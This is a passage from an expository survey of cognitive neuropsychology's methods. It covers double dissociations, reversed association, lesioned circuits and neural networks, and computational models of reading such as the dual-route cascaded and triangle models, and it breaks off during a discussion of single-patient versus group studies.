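The field's best-known reading cases pass the stricter test. MP read invented words far better than WB, and WB very probably read exception words better than MP. This pattern is hard to explain as a difference in how much of one resource each patient had.

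### Reversed association

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that even patients like C and D don't prove that there are two separate components. The argument against a single resource assumes that both tasks improve with more of it, but some changes to a system help one task and harm the other. Davies describes a network by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which changing a single setting produced a double dissociation. The setting controlled how strongly signals affected the hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. At low settings the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules, and at high settings it did better on exceptions.

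Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It needs at least three patients or conditions. Scores on the two tasks must move in the same direction across some of them and in opposite directions across others.

Suppose a fifth patient, E, scores 30 on task 1 and 20 on task 2. D scores higher than E on both tasks, while C and D differ in opposite directions on the two tasks. As before, a resource that helps both tasks cannot explain the difference between C and D. A resource that helps task 1 and harms task 2 can explain it, but E, who has the lowest score on task 1, should then have the highest score on task 2, and E has the lowest. The three patients' scores therefore rule out every explanation by a single quantity, provided that performance on each task either always improves or always worsens as the quantity increases.

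That proviso matters because Kello and colleagues had trained their network at a middle setting. If performance on both kinds of item is best there, and lowering the setting mainly harms exceptions while raising it mainly harms new items, then varying that one setting can also produce a reversed association. Even when the proviso holds, a reversed association shows only that the patients differ in more than one respect, not that either task has its own component.

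### Parts that serve both tasks

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, gives an example of how this can happen. In it, people need the same two components to name both rectangles and ovals, but the first handles rectangles more easily and the second handles ovals more easily. Slight damage to the first leaves a patient able to name only rectangles, and slight damage to the second leaves a patient able to name only ovals. The double dissociation correctly indicates two components, but neither is specific to one shape.

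Chater describes a double dissociation between two tasks that normally make the same demands. People usually stand and use their right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the left one but can hardly write, while someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from how people can compensate for each injury. This possibility complicates inference in cognitive neuropsychology, because patients have often had months or years to find ways round their deficits.

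Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, tested the inference in 1991 on a device whose design they knew. The device was a circuit of the kind computers use to store one binary digit. It has seven logic gates, each of which performs one simple operation on ones and zeros. The circuit can do two tasks. In repetition, it copies each digit of its input as it arrives. In rehearsal, it ignores new input and keeps producing the last digit it received.

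Chater and Ganis worked out what would happen if they cut each wire in turn or broke each gate in various ways. Five lesions abolished repetition but spared rehearsal, and nine did the reverse. They counted another 16 that disrupted both, although their breakdown of this group adds up to only 13. A neuropsychologist with these results would probably draw one box for repetition, another for rehearsal and a third to choose between them.

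The circuit does not have a separate component for each task. The closest box-and-arrow model has one part that admits or blocks the input and another that holds the current digit, and both tasks use both parts. On that model, damage to either part should disrupt both tasks, so the double dissociation would lead a researcher to reject the most accurate diagram available.

The inference fails here because gates can break in different ways, not just lose different amounts of a resource. A broken gate might always produce a one, always produce a zero, or pass on only one of its two inputs. Two faults of the same severity can therefore affect the two tasks quite differently.

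Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) carried out a larger version of this exercise in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated each of the roughly 3,500 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two.

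Engineers know that these transistors carry out elementary operations, such as parts of the addition of two binary numbers, which one game happened to need while it was starting and another did not. The logic of dissociation would wrongly suggest that some of them might be dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but showed almost nothing about what those transistors do.

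The choice of tasks was part of the problem. A game is a program that runs on the chip, and nobody designed any part of the hardware for it. If Jonas and Kording had tested the chip on adding and storing numbers, their lesions might have identified parts that an engineer would recognise. Cognitive neuropsychologists usually do choose tasks to match the components they are looking for. For example, they ask patients to read invented words because a theory predicts that these words need a particular route. But the result then depends on how good that theory is. Researchers who remove parts of language models face the same difficulty.

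### Small networks, large networks and chance

A defender might answer that circuits and chips are too unlike brains, because they can depend on a single tiny part. Shallice made this objection in 1988 to early simulations with very small connectionist models. He saw no sign that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network, one that spreads its work across so many units that no single unit matters much.

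Bullinaria and Chater (1993) tested this question in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*. One of their networks had 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units. It learned to copy a string of eight binary digits, but to flip each of the last three if the first four were all ones or all zeros. The main rule applied to 224 strings and the exception to 32.

When Bullinaria and Chater removed one connection, the network made errors on half of the exceptional strings but on only 0.4 per cent of the regular ones. When they removed another, it made errors on 41.5 per cent of the regular strings and on none of the exceptional ones. These results show the same pattern as the scores of patients C and D, so a single resource cannot explain them.

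The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but some units and connections still had a large influence on its output. In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater reported that as they made their networks larger and more distributed, the double dissociations disappeared. Only single dissociations remained, and the irregular items were always more impaired.

Bullinaria later explained why, using a network with 100 hidden units. During training, each regular item changes the connections in ways that help the other regular items, while the changes for irregular items partly cancel out. The network therefore learns regular items sooner and produces them with a greater margin for error. Damage reduces this margin, so the items learned earliest tend to survive longest. He found that researchers may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to trust the results of a lesion.

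This seemed to support the traditional inference, because if distributed networks produce only single dissociations, a double dissociation in patients is evidence against them. But Bullinaria found an exception in Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense, where damage harmed its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. Marchman had shown the model the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones, and Bullinaria argued that their frequency had outweighed their irregularity.

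He then trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. He obtained a double dissociation like that of C and D in a fully distributed network by choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections.

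Bullinaria himself asked whether such careful balancing was unnatural. In language, at least, it may be natural. Irregular words that people seldom use tend to become regular or die out, so most surviving irregular words are common. Any comparison of regular and irregular words in patients is therefore likely to mix the effects of regularity and frequency.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) damaged a single-route network and argued that the apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. Most random lesions harm both tasks to a similar degree, but a few harm one task much more than the other, and a few do the opposite.

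Plunkett and Bandelow tested this idea in 2006. They trained a network to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. By their strictest definition, a copy had kept an ability if it scored at least 95 per cent of the undamaged network's level, and had lost it if it scored 50 per cent or less. By this definition, 126 copies kept regular verbs but lost irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse.

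Davies estimates from these results that a single-route system has about a 1.3 in a million chance of producing a double dissociation. This matches the probability that two copies drawn at random will include one of the 126 and the single opposite case, which is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). On that estimate, chance is a very poor explanation of a double dissociation in patients.

But neuropsychologists see many patients and write about the most striking ones, rather than drawing two at random. A random sample of 1,000 damaged copies would have about a 7 per cent chance of containing both kinds of case, and the full set of 13,720 did contain both. A double dissociation is therefore much less surprising if researchers saw many patients before they found it.

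In this single-route network, one dissociation was more than a hundred times as common as the other. Damage to a system with two routes might produce a more even balance. If so, how often each dissociation occurs would be a better test of the two theories than whether both occur. Researchers would need to record those frequencies, which they cannot estimate from a pair of hand-picked patients.

### Real parts with the wrong labels

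Some networks produce double dissociations reliably, and not because they are small or by chance. In 1984, Warrington and Shallice described patients who had lost much of their knowledge of living things but knew far more about manufactured objects. Other patients showed the reverse. An obvious explanation is that the mind stores the two categories separately.

Martha Farah and James McClelland offered another explanation in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (1991). Their network represented meaning with 60 units for what things look like and 20 for what they do or what people use them for. They trained it on ten living and ten non-living things. They had asked volunteers to mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions, and they matched the network to the results. Living things had on average 16.1 visual features and 2.1 functional ones, while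 non-living things had 9.4 and 6.7.

Damage to the visual units mainly impaired the network's performance on living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired its performance on non-living things. The network had two distinct sets of units but no store for either category. A researcher who inferred from the double dissociation that it had one component for living things and another for non-living things would have been right about the number of components but wrong about what they contained.

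David Plaut reached a similar result with abstract and concrete words in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He wanted to explain how two patients read. CAV, whom Warrington described in 1981, read 55 per cent of abstract words correctly but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. PW, whom Patterson and Anthony Marcel described in 1977, read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. If the word lists were comparable, CAV read abstract words better than PW did, and PW read concrete words better than CAV did, which is the same pattern as C and D.

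Plaut's network, from his work with Shallice on deep dyslexia, had learned 40 words. A direct pathway led from a word's spelling to a rough version of its meaning, and "clean-up" units then adjusted this towards the exact meaning. When Plaut removed 20 per cent of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden units, the network read abstract words much worse than concrete ones. When he removed 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read concrete words worse than abstract ones.

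The network used both sets of connections for every word, but to different degrees. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tended to occur together. The clean-up units could therefore do more to restore the meaning of a concrete word from a rough initial pattern. Abstract words depended more on the direct pathway.

Bullinaria and Chater concluded that large distributed networks do not produce double dissociations. Bullinaria argues that Plaut's network does not refute this conclusion, although many readers thought it did. Plaut damaged two different places in the network, which contribute to the two kinds of word in different proportions, and each place behaves as the general theory predicts. Bullinaria thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the two places modules, and he suggests that dropping the word would reduce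 confusion. He repeats the argument in a shorter paper, *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*.

Bullinaria is right that Plaut's double dissociation reveals a real division in the network. Someone who knew only the results of the two lesions could correctly infer that the system has at least two parts that work differently. But neuropsychologists usually want to conclude that one component handles abstract words and another handles concrete ones, and Plaut is right that this would be false. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* traces the problem to the idea of a functional architecture. Researchers once took this to mean a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of representation, and Plaut's pathways do not fit that description.

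Farah used such results to make a general criticism in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994). She objected to what she called the locality assumption, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. This assumption is often false in a network whose parts constantly influence one another.

For example, when she and McClelland damaged only the visual units in their model of meaning, the network also became worse at retrieving the functional properties of living things. Living things have few functional features, and the units for those features had depended on support from the much larger number of visual units. A researcher who relied on the locality assumption would wrongly conclude that the functional units were damaged too.

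Farah found the same problem in research on attention. Patients with damage to one parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, are especially slow to notice something on the side of space opposite the damage when a cue has just drawn their attention to the same side as the damage. Michael Posner and colleagues had inferred that these patients had lost a component that disengages attention. Farah and others built a network in which units for the left and right sides competed with each other. When they damaged one side, the network showed the same slowness, although it had no component for disengaging attention.

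Patients are still informative if Farah's argument is right, and the traditional assumptions are partly compatible with it. In Davies's version of the transparency assumption, intact components keep working as before only as far as the damaged one allows. But a box-and-arrow model doesn't specify how far that is. To predict how damage to one part of an interactive system will affect the rest, researchers have to specify how the parts influence one another, and usually have to build a working model of the system and lesion it.

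### What perfect data could reveal

Each of these counterexamples concerns a particular system. Glymour asked more generally which facts about the functional architecture researchers could discover if all the field's assumptions were true and they could study an unlimited number of patients.

To make the task as easy as possible, he assumed that everyone starts with the same architecture, that damage only removes components or connections, that each ability needs every one of its normal pathways, and that a patient either has an ability or lacks it. He also assumed that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up. This last assumption is generous because strokes damage the brain unevenly.

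His main example has two inputs, say heard words and printed words, and two outputs, say speech and writing. The four resulting abilities are repeating a heard word, writing to dictation, reading aloud and copying. If each ability has its own direct connection, damage can remove any combination of abilities, which makes 16 possible profiles including the normal one. If all four pass through one central component, only ten profiles are possible.

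The central component rules out the other six because the four tasks share parts. A patient who can still repeat heard words and copy printed ones must have both inputs, both outputs and the central component intact, and so should be able to do all four tasks. If researchers find someone who can repeat and copy but cannot read aloud, they can reject the single central component.

Glymour showed that researchers can solve this problem by always choosing the architecture that allows every profile they have seen and as few others as possible. They will eventually settle on the right answer, although they can never be sure they have reached it, because the next patient might show a new profile. However, an architecture in which several pathways run separately to an output may allow exactly the same profiles as one in which they first meet at an extra junction. In that case, researchers can't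 distinguish the two, however many patients they study.

On these assumptions, Glymour sided with Caramazza against those who gave double dissociations a special status. The relevant evidence is which complete profiles of abilities occur. An association, a single dissociation or a double dissociation is useful if it belongs to a profile that some candidate architecture rules out.

The results become much worse once Glymour allows for partial damage. Suppose that all four abilities pass through the central component, but reading aloud needs the most from it. Mild damage could then abolish reading aloud and spare the other three, so a central component would produce the same profile that had counted against it. Because any of the four abilities might be the most demanding, researchers cannot distinguish even very simple architectures, and Glymour calls the attempt "hopeless" on these assumptions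 alone.

He did not conclude that cognitive neuropsychology was a waste of time. Researchers can again rule out some architectures if they know how demanding each ability is for each component. They therefore need evidence about these demands that is independent of the dissociation they are trying to explain. Studies of healthy people can supply some of it by showing which tasks people do more slowly or with more errors, but a task's overall difficulty does not show how hard it is for one particular component.

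### How far the odds should move

If no pattern of loss proves that there are separate components, researchers need a way to judge how strongly a given pattern supports them. Davies uses Bayes' theorem, in which the earlier odds in favour of two routes are multiplied by a ratio to give the new odds. The ratio is the probability of a double dissociation if there are two routes, divided by its probability if there is only one.

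Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two regions. Suppose a single-route system has a 0.001 chance of producing a double dissociation in two patients. A two-route system could have either of two arrangements, which he treats as equally likely. If both routes spread through the whole brain, the chance is still 0.001. If each route has its own region, the chance is 0.1 when the patients have lesions in different regions and zero when they have lesions in the same one. If the lesion sites are unknown and these two cases are equally likely, the average chance for a two-route system is 0.0255. The double dissociation therefore multiplies the odds of two routes over one by 25.5.

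Even with evidence of that strength, the two-route theory can remain less probable than the single-route theory. If other findings had already favoured a single route by 100 to 1, the double dissociation would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1.

The calculation also shows that lesion sites can help decide between two purely psychological theories, as long as each route is likely to be in the same place in both patients. If scans show that the two lesions are in different regions, as Teuber originally required, the ratio rises from 25.5 to 50.5.

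Davies made up these probabilities to show how the reasoning works. Nobody knows the true probabilities for reading or memory, and they depend on which rival theory a researcher has in mind. A double dissociation is strong evidence against a theory that makes one very unlikely, but very weak evidence against a network like Plaut's, which readily produces one.

The same is true of a single dissociation, which Chater points out can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. His example is WB, who could still read most real words but not invented ones. Bullinaria found that damaging his single-route models of reading could reproduce surface dyslexia but not phonological dyslexia, the pattern WB showed. WB's results were therefore a problem for such models even without MP's.

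## What did working computer models add to the diagrams?

WB's scores were evidence against Bullinaria's networks because researchers could damage those networks and see which errors followed. They can't do this with a box-and-arrow diagram because it doesn't specify what each component computes or how damage changes the computation.

The dual-route diagram of reading, for example, doesn't specify what happens when its two routes disagree. For "yacht", the lexical route retrieves the right pronunciation while the non-lexical route builds a wrong one. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) describes two answers from dual-route theorists. Some assumed a race, in which the faster route supplies the spoken word. Others assumed that the routes pool their output until there is enough to speak, but rarely explained how. If the non-lexical route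 sometimes won a race, healthy readers would sometimes rhyme "yacht" with "matched". In experiments, they mostly read exception words like "yacht" correctly but slowly, which fits pooling better.

A programmer has to settle such questions before the program will run. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, says that writing the program exposes gaps the theorist had not noticed. He adds that a program that succeeds at the task shows that the theory is one possible account of how people do it, though other programs might succeed in other ways. He also warns that impatient modellers fill the gaps with whatever makes the program run, "hacks rather than facts". Caramazza and Coltheart note that it is easier to find an experiment that distinguishes two theories once both exist as programs.

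### One lesion, several kinds of error

Deep dyslexia was a hard case for the diagrams because they did not explain why its symptoms occur together. Theorists attributed the semantic errors to a fault in finding the spoken word for a meaning, and the difficulty with abstract words to a loss of meaning. Plaut and Shallice recount that Coltheart, Patterson and Marshall asked in 1987 why, if the two faults were separate, nobody had met patients with only one of them.

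In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to their meanings, then removed single units. Only 1.4 per cent of its responses were wrong, but 59 per cent of those errors were the exact meaning of another word. The wrong word resembled the right one in spelling or meaning more often than chance.

Hinton and Shallice followed this up in 1991 with a network for 40 words of three or four letters, such as "cat", "cot" and "mug". It had 28 input units, each for one letter in one position, 40 hidden units, and 68 output units, each for a feature of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back, so that features could influence one another.

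At first the connections had small random strengths, so a word produced a meaningless pattern. To train the network, Hinton and Shallice switched on a word's letters, let activity circulate for seven steps and compared the meaning units with the correct meaning over the last three. They then used back-propagation to calculate how to change each connection to reduce the difference. After about 1,000 passes through the words, every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value.

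They then damaged one part of the network at a time by removing random units or connections, or by adding noise to the connection strengths. If the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning, and clearly closer to it than to any other word's, they counted that word as the response. Otherwise they recorded no response. For the input "cat", they classed "cot" as a visual error, "dog" as a semantic error, "rat" as both and "mug" as unrelated.

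Damage almost anywhere in the network produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than random responses would have. Plaut and Shallice found the same in a close copy of the network. The table shows what percentage of the copy's errors were of each kind.

| Connections removed | Visual | Visual and semantic | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling to hidden units | 46.7 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
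| Hidden to meaning units | 29.8 | 16.8 | 36.5 | 16.8 |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 14.3 |
| Errors chosen at random | 29.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 52.2 |

The figures for clean-up connections are unreliable because those lesions caused errors on only 0.3 per cent of trials, about 14 in all.

The way the network reaches a word's meaning explains why one lesion has several effects. Each possible pattern of meaning can be treated as a point in a space. The letters of "cat" first take the network to a point near the word's meaning, and the clean-up units then pull it the rest of the way. The meaning is called an attractor, and the region from which the network moves towards it is its basin. Networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so "cat" and "cot" start from nearby points even though their meanings are far apart. Training shapes the basins so that each starting point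 falls inside the right one.

Damage shifts the starting points or distorts the basins. The starting point for "cat" may then fall into the basin of "cot", whose starting point is nearby, or that of "dog", which has a similar meaning. In either case, the clean-up units complete the wrong word.

On a diagram, a patient who makes both visual and semantic errors seems to have damage in two places, but in the network one lesion is enough to cause both. The proportions of the errors are a better guide to the lesion's location, because damage nearer the spelling units produces relatively more visual errors and damage nearer the meaning units produces relatively more semantic ones.

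A single network could behave this way by accident, so Plaut and Shallice built five other designs, which differed in the number of units, the density of connections and the position of the clean-up units. Visual and semantic errors occurred together in all of them, but how often they occurred depended on where the clean-up units were. In a design that placed these units before the meaning units, removing 30 per cent of the connections beyond the clean-up units left 14 per cent of responses correct. The damaged network usually gave no response and almost never produced a wrong word, because nothing after the lesion could turn a corrupted pattern into a word.

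Other findings appeared in only some versions of the network. In the original, words similar to the target in both spelling and meaning replaced it more often than expected if the two kinds of similarity acted independently. Two patients had shown the same excess, but only some of the new designs did. One lesion to the original network also spared food names, with 75 per cent correct against 34 per cent for the next best category. This effect disappeared when Hinton and Shallice retrained the network from different random connection strengths. A researcher who had tested only the first network might have proposed a separate component for food.

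Plaut and Shallice also showed that a single lesion could produce some errors that had seemed to need two. They added a second network that turned meanings into speech. When they damaged only the first network, the two together sometimes made errors like GR's "orchestra" for "sympathy". The damaged network moved towards a visually similar word but did not fully reach its meaning, and the intact network settled on a word related to that meaning. Another version of the model, which Plaut reused in his 1995 work on double dissociation, included abstract and concrete words. Damage to its direct pathway from spelling to meaning made abstract words harder to read and led to more visual errors on them, as in patients. The same damage could therefore explain both the semantic errors and the difficulty with abstract words.

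The networks still fell far short of human reading. They were trained on only a few dozen words, and their designers had chosen the features that represented meaning largely by intuition. Most lesions also produced fewer errors than patients make. The networks also did not explain why people with deep dyslexia can hardly read invented words. Plaut and Shallice assumed, as earlier theorists had, that these patients had also lost the route from spelling to sound, and modelled only the route through meaning. They regarded their approach as an elaboration of box-and-arrow theory, not an alternative to it.

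### A diagram made to run

Coltheart, Kathleen Rastle and colleagues stayed even closer to the diagrams. *DRC* (2001) describes their dual-route cascaded model as a computational realisation of the dual-route theory. The model has a unit for every word in its vocabulary and a set of explicit letter-to-sound rules. The researchers wrote this structure into the program themselves. "Cascaded" means that each stage starts passing activity on before it has finished processing.

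The model works in cycles. In its lexical route, activity spreads from the visual features of letters to the letters, then to stored spellings, stored pronunciations and finally speech sounds. Activity also flows backwards, so a partly recognised word further activates its own letters. The lexical route begins to activate speech sounds on the fourth cycle. The non-lexical route starts with the first letter on the tenth cycle and adds another letter about every 17 cycles. The model responds when the speech sounds reach a set level of activity.

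When the model reads "yacht", both routes support the same first sound. The non-lexical route reaches the "a" after about 27 cycles and begins to support the vowel of "cat", then the sound of "ch". By then the lexical route has been supporting the correct sounds for some time. The model usually still pronounces the word correctly, but the conflict delays its response.

The lexical route has no entry for "shup", but similar words such as "shut" become partly active and contribute some of their sounds. The non-lexical route first activates the sound of "s", switches to "sh" when it reaches the "h", and then adds the other sounds.

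The original diagram had no timing, but the program predicts that an irregular pronunciation will delay a reader more the earlier it comes in the word. People do take longer when it is in the first position ("chef") than in the second ("shoe"), and longer in the second than in the third ("crow").

The researchers could also imitate brain damage without removing any part of the model. When they slowed access to the stored spellings, the model regularised exception words, especially rare ones, as people with surface dyslexia do. When they slowed the letter-to-sound rules, it misread invented words but not real ones, as in phonological dyslexia.

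The 2001 program could read only one-syllable words and had no working component for meaning, so it could not produce the semantic errors of deep dyslexia. It also accounted for disappointingly little of the variation in how quickly people read individual words. OpenDRC, an open-source version, lets other researchers examine the theory in detail. The program's success shows that researchers could keep the diagram and add the missing mechanism, so modelling did not simply replace the older approach.

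### A network that learns to pronounce

The main rival, the triangle model, has groups of units for spelling, sound and meaning, with connections between each pair. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland proposed it in 1989 but built only the pathway from spelling to sound. Their network had no entries for words and no explicit rules. It learned almost all of its 2,897 training words, but scored only 59 and 51 per cent on two lists of invented words, where skilled readers scored 94 and 89 per cent.

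Part of the trouble was how they had coded the letters. Each spelling unit responded to groups of three neighbouring letters, so the network had to learn the sound of "l" separately in "log", "glad" and "split", which share no such group. Plaut and colleagues instead used graphemes, which are letters or groups of letters that can stand for one sound. Each spelling unit in their network represented one grapheme at the beginning, middle or end of a syllable. The network had 105 of these units, 100 hidden units and 61 units for speech sounds.

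Every hidden unit and sound unit works in the same way. It adds up the signals it receives and turns the total into a level of activity between 0 and 1:

xⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

sⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Here sᵢ is the activity of unit i, which sends a signal to unit j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and bⱼ is unit j's own tendency to be active. A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of 4 gives 0.98. Additional input has less effect as a unit approaches its limit.

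The spelling "yacht" switches on the units for "y" at the beginning, "a" in the middle, and "c", "h", "ch" and "t" at the end. To pronounce it, the network must activate the sounds of "yot" and suppress the sounds that "a" and "ch" more often represent. No single unit stores the word, and training on it slightly changes many connections that are also used for other words. "Shup" switches on the units for "s", "h" and "sh" at the beginning, then "u" and "p". The network can pronounce it without having been trained on it, using connections learned from words such as "ship" and "cup".

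After 300 passes through 2,998 words, the network read all of them correctly except for spellings with two pronunciations, such as "lead", for which it could give only one. It was nearly as good as people at reading invented words. On those resembling regular words, such as "hean", it followed the usual rules 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.8 per cent for people. On those resembling exception words, such as "heaf", it followed them 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for people. Many of its departures from the rules were reasonable, such as rhyming "grook" with "took". It failed on "jinje" because none of its training words had a "j" at the end.

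Coltheart had long argued that no single procedure could accurately read both exception words like "pint" and nonwords like "zint". He acknowledged that if a single network could do it, the question would be which procedure people use. Reading speed was an obvious source of evidence. People read common words faster than rare ones, and exception words slow them down most when the words are rare, which dual-route theorists attributed to slow retrieval.

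Plaut and colleagues derived the same pattern from a simpler network without hidden units. Its output units range from −1 to 1, and it strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. The activity of an output unit for a given word is

s = f(ε Σₚ FₚsₚOₚ)

The sum runs over all the training words. Fₚ is how often word p appeared in training, sₚ is the correct value of the output unit for that word, and Oₚ is how many letters it shares with the word being read. The constant ε is the learning rate, and f is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Training words with similar spellings push the output toward the correct value if they have the same sound as the word being read, and away from it if they don't.

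Their example has ten words: "pint", five that rhyme with "mint" and four that rhyme with "fine". The output should be 1 for the vowel of "fine" and −1 for the vowel of "mint". If every word appears equally often, the output for "pint" is −0.46, so the network regularises it without rules. The same equation gives 0.46 if "pint" is twice as common, 0.91 if it is three times as common and 0.99 if it is four times as common. The gains shrink as the output approaches its limit, so words with similar spellings but different pronunciations have less effect on a common word. The full network learns by correcting its errors, which lets it read even rare exceptions correctly.

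Two very different mechanisms can therefore explain why exception words slow readers down more when they are rare. Researchers cannot use this finding to choose between them without damaging the models or running further experiments.

### How the two models divide the work

Plaut and colleagues trained their network without using meaning, and damaging it only partly reproduced surface dyslexia. One patient, KT, read 26 per cent of rare exception words correctly but every invented word. Any lesion that made the network as poor as KT at reading exception words also made it poor at reading invented ones.

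They then trained another network whose sound units received extra input, standing in for the pathway through meaning. With this support, the spelling-to-sound pathway never fully learned the rare exception words. On its own, it read about 70 per cent of them after 400 training passes and about 30 per cent after 2,000, but it remained almost perfect on regular and invented words. Removing the support produced surface dyslexia, which was mild after the shorter training and severe after the longer.

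On this account, reading "yacht" depends partly on meaning, while reading "shup" depends on the learned pathway from spelling to sound. The regularisations in surface dyslexia come from that pathway working without its usual help from meaning, even if the injury did not damage the pathway itself. The model predicts that people who lose the meanings of words will also misread exception words, unless they had relied unusually little on meaning before. Researchers have tested this prediction on patients.

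The dual-route cascaded model and the triangle model both have two ways to get from print to speech, so the slogan "one route or two" overstates the difference between them. They differ in how the pathway that reads nonwords such as "shup" handles exception words. This pathway regularises all of them in the dual-route cascaded model, but can learn many of them in the triangle model.

Plaut and colleagues also checked whether the hidden units of their first network had divided into two routes. They removed each unit in turn and counted how many exception words and how many invented words the network then handled substantially worse. Separate routes should have produced a negative correlation between the two counts, but it was positive, at 0.25.

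Coltheart had doubted this kind of check when he discussed an earlier network that also had 100 hidden units. Its training set contained about 700 exception words, so there were too few units to assign a separate one to each word. With more hidden units, training might have produced a different solution. He pointed out that designers know how they have wired a trained network but still have to discover its functional architecture. He preferred models whose architecture the theorist specifies in advance.

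### Can such models fit anything?

Coltheart's doubts are related to Harley's complaint that computer models can fit any data. Lambon Ralph replied that anyone who has struggled to build one knows they can't. He also noticed that critics attack models both for explaining everything and for failing to explain every finding, and that sometimes the same reviewer makes both criticisms.

He is right that a particular model can fail. Seidenberg and McClelland's network visibly failed to read invented words well, a weakness that a vague arrow in a diagram could have hidden. But its successor worked better largely because the designers had changed how they represented letters and sounds. They could also match milder or more severe surface dyslexia by choosing how long to train the network, on the assumption that patients had relied on meaning to different degrees before their injuries. Without independent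 evidence of that reliance, a good match to one patient is weak support for the model.

Specifying the architecture in advance still leaves modellers free to choose the settings, and the dual-route cascaded model works only if they choose carefully. It misreads invented words if its lexical route is too strong, and exception words if that route is too weak. A result is stronger evidence if it persists when modellers change the design for reasons other than producing that result. The mixture of errors in deep dyslexia persisted across several designs, but the excess of errors similar to the target word in both spelling and meaning did not.

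Modellers also have to choose how to imitate an injury. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) identified five common methods: cutting connections, adding noise to their strengths, weakening them all by the same proportion, removing units, and adding noise to the units' activity. Most researchers had used one method and assumed that the others would give the same result. Plaut and Shallice had provided some support for this assumption by finding that three kinds of damage had equivalent effects on their networks.

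In 2007, however, Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that two progressive brain diseases can affect knowledge of meaning differently because each corresponds to a different kind of damage to the same network. Cutting connections made the network worse at naming things in general, whereas adding noise to the connections harmed its naming of animals more than its naming of artefacts.

Guest and colleagues tried to replicate this twice and succeeded once. They traced the discrepancy to differences in the training examples, specifically how many features the animals and artefacts had and how often those features occurred together. When they used the examples from an earlier version of the same model, cutting connections impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals. The kind of damage alone therefore could not explain the difference between the diseases.

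In a second model, which simulated routine sequences of actions, Guest and colleagues found that every method of simulating damage had equivalent effects, except weakening all the connections. The choice of method does not always matter, but modellers cannot assume that it makes no difference. This is a greater problem for claims about particular diseases than for the account of deep dyslexia, whose main result held for several kinds of damage.

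Most simulations also test a network immediately after damaging it, whereas patients have often had months to recover. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph therefore damaged a replica of the 1996 reading network and retrained it to see whether relearning could help explain the dissociations in patients.

Sometimes a model must include information about the lesion itself. Lambon Ralph and colleagues found that some people with semantic dementia had much more trouble naming pictures than others whose knowledge of meaning was equally impaired. Naming was worst in those with more damage to the left temporal lobe than to the right. When the researchers built this difference between the two sides into a simple network, damage to meaning alone reproduced the variation in naming, whereas a diagram would suggest that the worse namers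 had a second deficit, in finding words.

A computer model of this kind predicts how performance on different tasks should change as damage becomes more severe. One person with a stable injury cannot show that relationship, so researchers could find it only by comparing several patients.

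## Should theories rest on single patients or on series of patients?

Since the 1980s Caramazza had argued that researchers should draw conclusions about the normal mind from patients studied one at a time, including in a 1986 paper subtitled "The case for single-patient studies". He mainly objected to the traditional group study, in which researchers average the scores of people with the same diagnosis and compare the result with the average for healthy people.

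### What an average can hide

*Heterogeneity of deficits in developmental dyslexia and implications for methodology* restates Caramazza's objection that researchers have no theoretical justification for averaging people whose deficits differ. Patient MP, for example, could read invented words but not most exception words, while patient WB could read most nouns but hardly any invented words. If we use WB's score for nouns in place of a score for exception words, the two patients average 55 per cent on invented words and about 67 per cent on exception words. Those averages describe someone who is moderately bad at both, which neither patient is. Testing more patients of both kinds would make the averages more precise, but they would still hide the two dissociations.

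Choosing patients with the same diagnosis doesn't solve the problem if, as Caramazza believed, every patient's damage is as individual as a snowflake.

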